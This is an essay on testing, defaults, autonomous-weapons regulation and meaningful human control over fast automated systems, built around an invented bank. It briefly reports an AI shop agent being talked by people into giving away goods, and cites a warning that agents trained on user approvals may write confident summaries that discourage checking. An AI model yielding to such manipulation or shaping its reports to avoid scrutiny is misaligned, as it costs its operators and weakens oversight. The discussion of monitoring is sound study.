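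### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system gets through 3,000 independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1 percent.

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. A system with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than one time in 20. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.1 percent, and at a million decisions a day, that rate means 1,000 failures a day.

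| Test cases | Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at a million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 1,580 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound. But a system that fails 100 times a day at that volume would also pass the 3,000-case test about 74 percent of the time, so passing does little to distinguish it from a much better system. If developers fix a fault and run the same cases again, the bound no longer holds, because they have fitted the system to the test.

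For an agent, what a test shows also depends on whether a trial is a single action or a whole task. If 3,000 single actions pass, up to 0.1 percent of actions may still fail, and a task of 200 actions could then have an 18 percent chance of containing a failure. Testing 3,000 whole tasks limits the possible failure rate for tasks, but someone has to judge each one, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes a task. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures, because its makers built it to work without step-by-step instructions. An agent with 20 tools can make ten calls in about 10 trillion different sequences, even before counting the inputs to each call.

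The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. A test, like a small trial release, can miss rare cases. A type of case that makes up 1 in 100,000 decisions has a 97 percent chance of not appearing among 3,000 random ones. Random tests are even less informative about an opponent, because a fraudster who knows of a gap will use it every time, however rare such cases are among honest payments.

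A system's good record can stop being a reliable guide when its environment changes. Cloudflare produced a feature file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If none had exceeded the limit for a year, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 35,000 files. After the database permissions changed, every file generated from an updated part of the database was too large.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost, and once proposed to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. A later version with better tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. But the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a game console at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where different people were trying to get free goods out of it.

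The same paper argues that the European Union's AI Act has a related weakness. The Act relies heavily on assessing a system before it reaches the market. It assumes that the system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk, which may not hold for an agent that adapts as it works. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before such agents were in wide use, so they are to some extent a case its drafters did not foresee.

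The bank can estimate how incomplete its list of cases is with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Staff sort past cases into types, count the types that appeared exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of cases. The result estimates the chance that the next case will be of a type not yet seen. If staff sort 3,000 refund requests and 12 types appear only once, they can expect about 0.4 percent of future requests to be of a new type. At 200 requests a day, that is nearly one a day. The estimate depends on how finely staff divide the types, and it fails if the mix of requests changes.

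### Choosing what happens when no rule fits

In economics, the owner of an asset normally decides on any use of it that a contract does not mention. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this the residual right of control in a 1986 paper. In an automated system, the default action determines who decides when the rules do not cover a case. If the default is to continue, the software decides. If it is to ask, a staff member decides. If it is to refuse, nothing happens until someone writes a new rule.

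| Default | Suits | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Harm that nobody can undo, where waiting is cheap | The blocked action was itself protecting someone, or many honest cases arrive together |
| Continue | Small or reversible harm, with other checks still running | Someone can create the gap on purpose |
| Fall back to older settings or a simpler mode | Systems that can run safely that way for a while | The old settings no longer suit the situation |
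| Ask a person | Few cases, with time to understand them | The queue fills up or nobody answers |

People can exploit a default once they learn it. If the bank releases payments that its fraud software cannot read, fraudsters will send unreadable ones. If it refuses them, someone who wants to disrupt the bank can flood it with unreadable payments.

Unforeseen cases also tend to arrive in groups. Suppose a new digital wallet becomes popular and sends a bank 50,000 payments a day in a format that no rule covers. Refusing them would anger thousands of honest customers, and the bank's reviewers could not check them all. A rule set in advance could instead release unmatched payments below 50 dollars until they total 100,000 dollars in a day, and hold the rest. This would limit the loss even if nobody had predicted the wallet.

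Combining defaults in a fixed order often works better than using one. After its outages, Cloudflare decided that its software should use the last settings known to work wherever possible. If there are none, its engineers have decided case by case whether the software should continue with reduced functions or stop. The bot detector continues, because unfiltered traffic is better for customers than no website. The company now also releases changes to settings gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. A bot file a few hours old is probably still useful, but old settings would work less well for the invented bank, because a threshold from before a fraud wave could let thousands of frauds through.

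A system that asks a person what to do also needs a default for when the person does not answer. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The bank needs a similar rule for held payments, because British law ends the hold after four business days even if no one has reviewed them.

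Defaults cannot help when a rule seems to fit. The Tornado matched the criteria for a missile, the trapped water kept the pressure above the alarm setting, and two refunds of 450 dollars were each within the limit. To catch some of these cases, the bank could treat a payment as unmatched if its amount, country or type falls outside the range of its test cases, even if a rule applies. The fraud screen already sends reviewers about 26,000 payments on a normal day, which leaves them time for about 6,000 more. The check can refer at most 0.06 percent of payments, so the bank would have to extend its tests to cover any other payments outside that range.

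## Limits set before a weapon is launched

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it uses sensor readings to select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike, and nobody can undo a mistaken attack. The operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The operator's control must therefore come mostly from limits set before launch. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, governments have spent 12 years discussing what those limits should achieve.

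### How an operator bounds a weapon

Take an invented weapon that circles over an area and attacks air-defence radars.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Signals that match two listed radar models | A harmless transmitter has a similar signal |
| Area | A 5-kilometre square with no town in it | Something harmless appears inside the square |
| Duration | 30 minutes, after which the weapon disarms itself | The situation changes within the 30 minutes |
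| Number of engagements | One | The one attack hits the wrong thing |

The number of false targets likely to appear after launch is proportional to the area a weapon searches multiplied by how long it searches. Suppose staff have checked that the area is clear, but harmless transmitters that the weapon would mistake for radars switch on about once an hour in every 1,000 square kilometres. If the weapon searches a 20-kilometre square for six hours, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one will switch on. Cutting the time to 30 minutes lowers the chance to 18 percent, and cutting the area to a 5-kilometre square instead lowers it to 14 percent. Doing both lowers it to 1.2 percent.

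A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage even if these estimates are wrong, as the daily budget does for the bank's refund agent. The limit has to cover the whole group, because 30 weapons limited to one attack each can still make 30 attacks. An enemy may jam the radio link that the weapons need to keep a shared count, so the surest way to limit the total is to launch fewer weapons.

The operator also needs to know that the limits will stay as set. *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Human Rights Watch statement to the treaty talks, lists the forms of control in that week's draft text. They included limits on where, when and against what people may use a weapon, on the scale of its use and on how many attacks it may make. Only a human decision could change its targets or mission parameters, and people had to be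 able to deactivate it. People cannot deactivate a weapon by radio if the link fails, so the invented weapon disarms itself after 30 minutes.

### What the expert group agreed

On September 4, 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a non-binding report on elements of a possible agreement. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the elements to the convention's members the following week, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and they specify how people exercise both.

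The phrase had changed during the talks. The group's draft from the previous December, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Brazil praised this wording as an elegant way to reflect that the control required depends on the weapon, its surroundings and its mission, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. By the last day, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", according to another automatic United Nations transcript.

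In that order, the word "human" describes only the judgement. Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch had urged the group to apply it to both "judgement" and "control". The organisation still reads the adopted text as requiring human control, but a government could cite the wording to argue that control by software counts.

The group also cut several provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States weakened the text, which no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and development of weapons. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises a Washington Post report based on documents and three unnamed people, says that the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified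 by AI before an attack.

Those cuts matter more together than separately. A weapon's own selection can be somewhat unreliable if a person reviews every target, but without that review the operator has to be able to predict what the weapon will do within its limits. The text no longer explicitly requires either the review or the predictability. According to the chair, it still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which could partly make up for the cuts if governments interpret it strictly.

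The group's working definition also depends on how the operator chooses a target. The chair recorded that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category, such as tanks, and the system picks which objects within it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The definition also covers whatever a system can do, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by stating a different purpose.

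### Two more years

At a meeting in Geneva in November 2026, the convention's members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that the members chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

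By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. That majority is not enough, because the parties decide by consensus. The United States and Russia oppose a binding agreement. Russia's delegate said human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Austria, which wanted negotiations to begin, warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the open issues.

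### Whether limits set beforehand are enough

Türkiye gave the clearest defence of control in advance. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In Türkiye's view, weapons may perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. It also held that the references create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

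Türkiye was stating its own understanding, which does not bind other governments. Its reading that the draft does not require constant supervision is plausible, since the limits on time, area and number of attacks would make little sense if a person had to direct the weapon at every moment. The claim that the text adds nothing to existing law is more doubtful. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair moved the requirement for judgement and control from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. But the chair was revising a draft, and the group may not have agreed on what the move implied.

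The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thinks that some weapons must be banned because limits on their use would not be enough. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The July draft contained neither provision, although the ICRC considered it a good enough basis for negotiations. After the November conference, the ICRC again called for a ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people directly.

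Both proposals concern facts that can change between launch and attack. A tank will still be a military object an hour after launch, but the ICRC points out that a civilian bus carrying soldiers at launch may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon arrives. A soldier's status can change within seconds, because the law protects anyone who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. An operator who sets the target type as "enemy soldiers" therefore relies on information that may be out of date by the time of the attack, and a shorter time limit helps little when the change takes seconds.

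The distinction isn't perfect, because a tank crew can surrender too, and a weapon that recognises only the tank would miss the surrender. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can have significant advantages for complying with humanitarian law, which might be true where the alternative is a frightened soldier or a less accurate shell. But that argument is about recognising targets accurately, while most of the ICRC's examples depend on whether attacking the target is lawful at that moment.

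The ICRC also worries that once armies adopt weapons that target people, police forces might use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups might also acquire or modify them, and the limits set by a careful commander would not apply to these new users.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. It called the November decision a "watered-down mandate" and warned that delay puts civilians at risk.

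### Different levels for different weapons

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that no single level of control suits every weapon. They draw on five levels that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey described.

| Level | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
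| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Carries out the attack |
| 2 | Chooses among suggested targets | Suggests targets |
| 3 | Approves the target before any attack | Selects the target |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the attack | Selects the target and attacks unless stopped |
| 5 | Nothing after activation | Selects the target and attacks |

A weapon controlled only by limits set before launch is at level 5. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide and still fired, so a high level on paper does not guarantee good judgement.

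Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to serve three purposes for every weapon. A person should be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack, someone should be legally answerable for the result, and moral agents should make the decisions about people's lives and property. They propose applying the strictest levels of control by default, because nobody can be certain how autonomous weapons will behave. States could allow less control only for exceptions listed in an international agreement.

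A gun that protects a warship from incoming missiles may have four seconds to fire. Nobody can examine and approve each target in that time, so requiring approval would leave the ship undefended. Its targets are missiles, and few civilians are on the open sea. These are good reasons to exempt the gun from the approval requirement. Neither reason applies to a weapon that searches a town for fighters, since its users can often wait and a mistake would kill people who live there.

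Brazil's argument for "context-appropriate" control also starts from the observation that control should vary with the setting. The disagreement is over who decides when less control is enough. Russia's position would let each state decide for itself, and each would be tempted to find that its own weapons need little supervision. A list of exceptions written in advance removes that temptation, much as a shutdown rule set by an outside owner does for a plant manager. But governments would have to agree on the list, and they have so far failed to reach that kind of agreement. The list would also go out of date, and a navy with a new defensive weapon might have to wait years for 128 states to add it.

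### A directive written before the mission

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" to keep commanders responsible for weapons that act too fast for them to follow. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would deliberate slowly with experts, away from the pressure of battle, and then record what they authorise the weapon to do.

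Under Devitt's conditions, people are morally responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, were capable of making it and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Commanders would therefore need to work with the system in development, exercises and simulation before signing anything.

The speed of the simulation would depend on the weapon.

- For a fast system, such as one that counters cyberattacks, the simulation runs slowly enough for people to work through each decision, including the probabilities behind it.
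- For a slow system, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, it runs faster than reality, so that people do not lose concentration between events.
- For a swarm, the software runs many risky scenarios at high speed, and people study the range of results to write guidance.

Slowing the simulation of the ship's gun by a factor of 30 would stretch a four-second engagement to two minutes, so a commander could go through 200 engagements in less than seven hours. This would help the commander learn how the gun behaves and notice a badly chosen limit. It would be weak evidence that the gun is safe, because even 200 correct decisions rule out only error rates above about 1.5 percent, and only in situations like those simulated.

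The comparison with medicine is weakest on consent. A patient's directive has moral authority because it governs the patient's own body, whereas a commander's directive authorises harm to people who have not consented. The commander's directive can record who made the decision and on what information, but it cannot make the decision legitimate in the way a patient's signature does.

Doctors and relatives applying a medical directive can also see that a case is not the one the patient had in mind, and can ask what the patient would have wanted. A weapon that has lost its radio link can only apply the terms it has. Even though people interpret medical directives, Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider criticized them in *Enough* (2004), arguing that people often do not know what they will want, that their preferences change and that their instructions are hard to apply. They recommended appointing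 a person to decide instead, which a weapon at level 5 does not allow.

In other ways a commander is better placed than a patient. Patients may write a directive years before it applies, about an illness they have never had, whereas a commander can write a new one before every launch, for a known area and a 30-minute period, and can study what happened last time. The analogy therefore works best for short, tightly bounded missions and worst for a weapon left to patrol for months.

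If a commander is responsible only for what was reasonably foreseeable, Devitt's conditions may leave nobody to blame for an attack of a kind that no rehearsal showed. Military law could partly address this by holding commanders responsible for launching a weapon in conditions they knew they had not rehearsed. Devitt's chapter leaves such requirements open because it offers a method and does not specify legal or ethical limits for particular weapons.

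### Reported civilian-harm limits in Gaza

The hardest limit to set in advance is how many civilian deaths an attack may cause. Humanitarian law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. This standard requires judgment, and an army that gives its officers a number turns it into a fixed rule. Press reports in 2024 said that the Israeli military had done this in Gaza. The military disputes parts of those reports.

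In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, that an AI system of that name had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

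The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts examine targets independently, and that its procedures require an assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target.

A later New York Times investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order on October 7, 2023, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier conflicts, the limit had sometimes been five and only rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack but said it had followed the law.

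People approved these strikes, so the weapons were not autonomous. But if the officers' account is right, the limit set beforehand mattered more than the approval. In twenty seconds an officer can check whether a target is a man and whether the expected deaths are within the limit, but cannot weigh those deaths against the value of killing one junior fighter. If the limit of 20 is a ceiling, a strike expected to kill 12 civilians still requires that judgement. An officer who treats the limit as permission skips it and uses the number in place of the legal test.

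A limit per strike also does not cap the total number of civilians put at risk. The Times reported that a further order on October 8 capped that total at 500 a day. At the limit of 20 civilians each, 25 strikes would reach that cap. Commanders lifted it two days later.

Both sides agree that people were involved, but they disagree over whether those people assessed each strike individually. Records of the expected deaths, the anticipated advantage and the time spent on each approval could settle this, but the military has not published them.

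## Judging whether control in advance is meaningful

A person can choose every setting of a system and still have little control over it if they misunderstand what the settings do or learn of mistakes too late to correct them. Meaningful human control usually means enough involvement for people to steer a system's conduct and answer for it, though people disagree about what counts as enough. For the invented bank, the question is whether anyone controls the 99.7 percent of payments that no person looks at.

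### Tracking and tracing

Much of the later work builds on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The paper begins with the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, whatever produces the action must be able to respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps him from going outside to help a stranger fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. The paper turns these tests into two conditions for the systems that people act through.

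The first condition is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, including circumstances that have not yet arisen. One image classifier reliably separated wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The bank's fraud screen could have the same defect if most past frauds happened at night. It would catch similar frauds, but it would also hold a nurse's rent payment made after a late shift. Staff can test for this by changing one fact at a time in old cases. If moving an otherwise ordinary payment from 3 a.m. to 3 p.m. releases it, the screen is reacting to the time of day. If replacing a ten-year-old payee account with a day-old one never changes the decision, the screen isn't using the account's age, which matters.

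The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the bank's analysts know the fraud score works badly for new customers, but think the head of payments is responsible for it. She knows she is responsible, but believes the score works equally well for everyone. Nobody at the bank meets the condition, although the staff together have all the necessary knowledge.

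Naming someone in a document does not close such a gap. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not satisfy tracing, because the driver would also need suitable training and a car that made it feasible to step in.

Tracking leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require them to be the operator's, so a self-driving car can follow traffic law against its passenger's wishes. They also accept that a system under meaningful control can do wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that systems should track the reasons people actually have, which may differ from their intentions. Someone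 who carries an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain, for example, is mistaken about her reasons. On this view, a screen that did exactly what the bank's managers wanted could still fail to track their reasons if they wanted the wrong thing.

Kozlovski adds that reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single option. The bank's choice to treat one missed fraud as equal to 200 false stops may be such a case, since 150 or 300 could be just as defensible. If so, no test can show that the screen uses the right ratio. An auditor can check only that someone with authority chose the ratio and recorded why, and that the screen applies it.

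### Attention and predictability

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, add two practical requirements. People need enough mental capacity to do the controlling, and the system's behaviour where it operates must be predictable enough.

People who give instructions in advance need what the paper calls anticipatory awareness, an accurate picture of situations that may arise later. In its example, someone sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. They control what the drone does if the village is as they imagined, but they may have lost control if the drone meets a funeral procession that nobody had thought of. The Harpy, a weapon that searches for radars and attacks them without further instructions, flies for at most two hours, so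 its operator has to foresee only what may happen in that time.

An operator can also instruct a system by giving it a goal. The operator then has to know how the system will turn that goal into actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise using this indirect control only for a compelling reason.

This standard works better as a measure of how much people control than as a strict test, which people would fail if their system ever met a situation they had not foreseen. In the earlier example of the refund agent, about 0.4 percent of requests were likely to be of a type that staff had never seen, so staff had this kind of control over at most 99.6 percent. The time between reviews matters in the same way as the Harpy's two hours, because people have to foresee what will happen during it. A bank that leaves its threshold unchanged for a year relies on someone having foreseen the fraud that would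 occur in that year.

Thinking ahead also takes effort. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite six questions that the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon says a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, ranging from whether an enemy could tamper with its software to whether staff could switch it off at once. They doubt that commanders will manage this just because a procedure requires it. Similarly, a bank manager who approves forty settings changes on a Friday afternoon is unlikely to have thought through any of them.

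### Choosing a type of action

The main objection to control in advance is that whoever sets a rule chooses only a type of action, not each individual action. The head of payments decided to hold first payments above 5,000 dollars, but she might have released one particular family's house deposit if somebody had asked her. In the debate about weapons, the philosopher Peter Asaro, among others, insists that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins.

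Defenders of control in advance reply that law and military command have long treated general decisions as real ones. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple whose rigged shotgun had shot a man looking for old bottles in their empty farmhouse. They had set it to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door, without knowing who that would be. For weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an argument by Roorda that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. If commanders use a weapon in conditions it does not suit, they are to blame for the results because they made that choice.

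These examples are better evidence of responsibility than of control. The couple answered for the shot, but their trap would also have fired at a firefighter. The comparison with military orders is also imperfect because a soldier can notice a case the officer did not have in mind and ask about it or refuse, while software can do so only if its designers prepared it to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to act at the moment of attack, but they reject the assumption that existing procedures are enough. Commanders may misjudge an unfamiliar system or not feel that its actions are theirs.

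How much the objection matters depends on how often the person who chose the type would have rejected the instance, which the bank can measure. The head of payments could decide 300 randomly chosen payments herself, which would take 15 hours at three minutes each. She should record each decision before she sees the software's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, because people tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen. If she disagrees with the software on 30 payments, the rule reflects her choices poorly. If she disagrees on none, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1 percent. She might still have decided up to 100,000 payments a day differently, so she should repeat the exercise on the kinds of payment where a mistake does most harm.

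### When a human overseer is only a reassurance

Many policies try to secure control by requiring a person to check an algorithm's decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if people meaningfully review the high-impact decisions.

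Green finds two flaws in the policies. Most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect of them. The policies therefore make it acceptable to use faulty algorithms and shift the blame for errors from agencies and suppliers to junior staff. Much of his analysis also applies outside government. In 2025, he told the Financial Times that the people overseeing decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

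Green wants institutions to oversee algorithms in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective. It would then have to publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Adding a human checker would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

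Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a decision, so his criticism is not aimed at thresholds and stop conditions. His alternative is itself a form of control in advance. But thresholds can give the same false comfort. A bank's board can be reassured as easily by hearing that a person set the threshold as by hearing that a person checks the result, and the bank should have to produce evidence for either claim. A private bank has no electorate to approve its fraud screen, although its regulator could review the bank's justification for it. A one-time approval also goes out of date when the bank retrains its model.

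In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that people still have to assess AI agents while the agents work, because tests before release and reviews of finished results both miss some errors. They added that if a company trains its agent on users' approvals, tired users may teach it to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

Their argument and Green's together suggest that real-time supervision of agents is both necessary and unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend measures that do not depend on an alert supervisor, including fixed bounds on what an agent may do without approval, later audits and planted errors. An agent that works for an hour leaves time for someone to step in, but the payment screen does not. People can still supervise the screen as a whole in real time, by watching how many payments it holds each minute and stopping it if the number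 jumps.

### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and safety components of regulated products. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, avoid relying on the system too much, interpret its outputs, and override or reverse them.

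The provider builds in some of the measures and leaves others to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act clearly obliges deployers to adopt every measure a provider specifies.

None of these duties applies yet, because in 2026 the Union delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. Even then they would probably not cover the bank's screen, because the Act lists credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud.

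The oversight duties are also awkward to apply to fast systems. Nobody can override a payment that has already gone through, so overseers of a fast payment system could only change its settings, stop it or reverse what it did. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the oversight rules ill-suited to agents that companies build to work largely without people. Mitchell and colleagues complain that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

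### Five questions for an audit

An auditor can turn these conditions into questions that have checkable answers.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the setting? | Everyone with access, and the log of recent changes | A supplier can replace the model without telling the bank |
| Do they understand its effects? | Their forecast of what a change would do, written before a replay | The forecast is wrong by a factor of two |
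| How fast do they learn of harm? | The date of each harm and the date they heard of it | They hear only from customers who complain |
| Can they revise the setting in time? | A timed drill, from first report to new setting | Approval takes longer than the harm |
| Who answers? | One person who knows the system's limits and accepts responsibility for it | The answer is a committee |

Asking people whether they feel in control is a poor way to judge whether they are. In Yan's experiment, the participants who wrote rules felt as much in control as the others, although they blocked less.

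The second question is easy to apply to the bank. Suppose the head of payments considers doubling the fraud threshold from 50 to 100. Under the bell curves used earlier, this would cut the honest payments stopped each day from about 25,200 to 12,000 and raise missed frauds from 422 to 514. If she expected missed frauds to double, she has misunderstood how the threshold affects them.

The answers to the third and fourth questions determine how much harm builds up before anyone corrects a mistake. Suppose the bank uses a new rule to decide a million of its 10 million daily payments, and 0.01 percent of those decisions cause harm that the bank never meant to accept. That is 100 harmful decisions a day. If staff review the rule weekly, it harms up to 700 people before the first correction.

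The weekly figure of 700 applies only if the harm is visible at the review and staff can change the rule the same day. The next table drops those conditions and gives the worst case, in which a fault starts just after a review.

| Review | Victims report | Changing the rule takes | Harms before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | At once | No time | 700 |
| Daily | At once | No time | 100 |
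| Weekly | After 10 days | 2 days | 1,600 |
| Daily | After 10 days | 2 days | 1,300 |

Daily reviews prevent most of the harm when reports arrive immediately, but less than a fifth of it when victims take ten days to notice. In that case the bank would gain more from getting an earlier signal, for example by asking the payee's bank the next morning whether the money has already left the account.

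Random checks would hardly help. A sample of 1,000 of the rule's decisions would contain no harmful ones about 90 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to check 30,000, which would take all 200 of them almost a full day. Counting customers' fraud reports is much more sensitive. The bank misses about 422 frauds on a normal day. If that number varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about 21, so 100 more would stand out as soon as customers reported them.

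### Other places of control

For a single payment that the screen releases, the settings are almost the only means of control, because nobody can act between the verdict and the transfer. But people have at least three other ways to control a fast system as a whole.

They decide whether and where to use it. If the bank limited the new rule to 100,000 payments a day until the rule had a track record, the worst week would bring 70 harms instead of 700, whatever the settings were. Green's proposal applies at this stage, as do some governments' proposals to ban certain autonomous weapons outright. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a similar view from the weapons debate, in which control is spread along a chain of people, many of them far from the weapon. A long chain makes tracing harder, because each person can assume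 that someone else understands the whole.

People can also reverse decisions. A reviewer settles each of the fraud screen's 26,000 provisional daily holds, so people do decide individual cases there. Reversal works less well for frauds the screen releases, because victims may notice only after the money has moved on. It also requires someone with the time and power to undo a decision, so a right to appeal does little if reviewers face the kind of caseload that Green describes at Gmail.

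Liability applies even later, but it affects how carefully people do everything else. Suppose that each harm costs 10,000 dollars, each review costs 3,000, and a fault occurs once a year at a random time. If reports arrive at once, daily reviews would prevent about 300 more harms a year than weekly ones, avoiding about 3 million dollars in losses for an extra 939,000 dollars in review costs. A bank that has to compensate its customers would therefore review daily, but one that leaves the losses with them would save money by reviewing weekly.

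Paying compensation does not prove that anyone had control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of civil liability require only a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The bank could therefore owe money for all 700 harms even if nobody on its staff understood the rule. Prosecuting the head of payments for them would be unfair, and probably unsuccessful, unless she had known what the rule was doing and had been able to change it.
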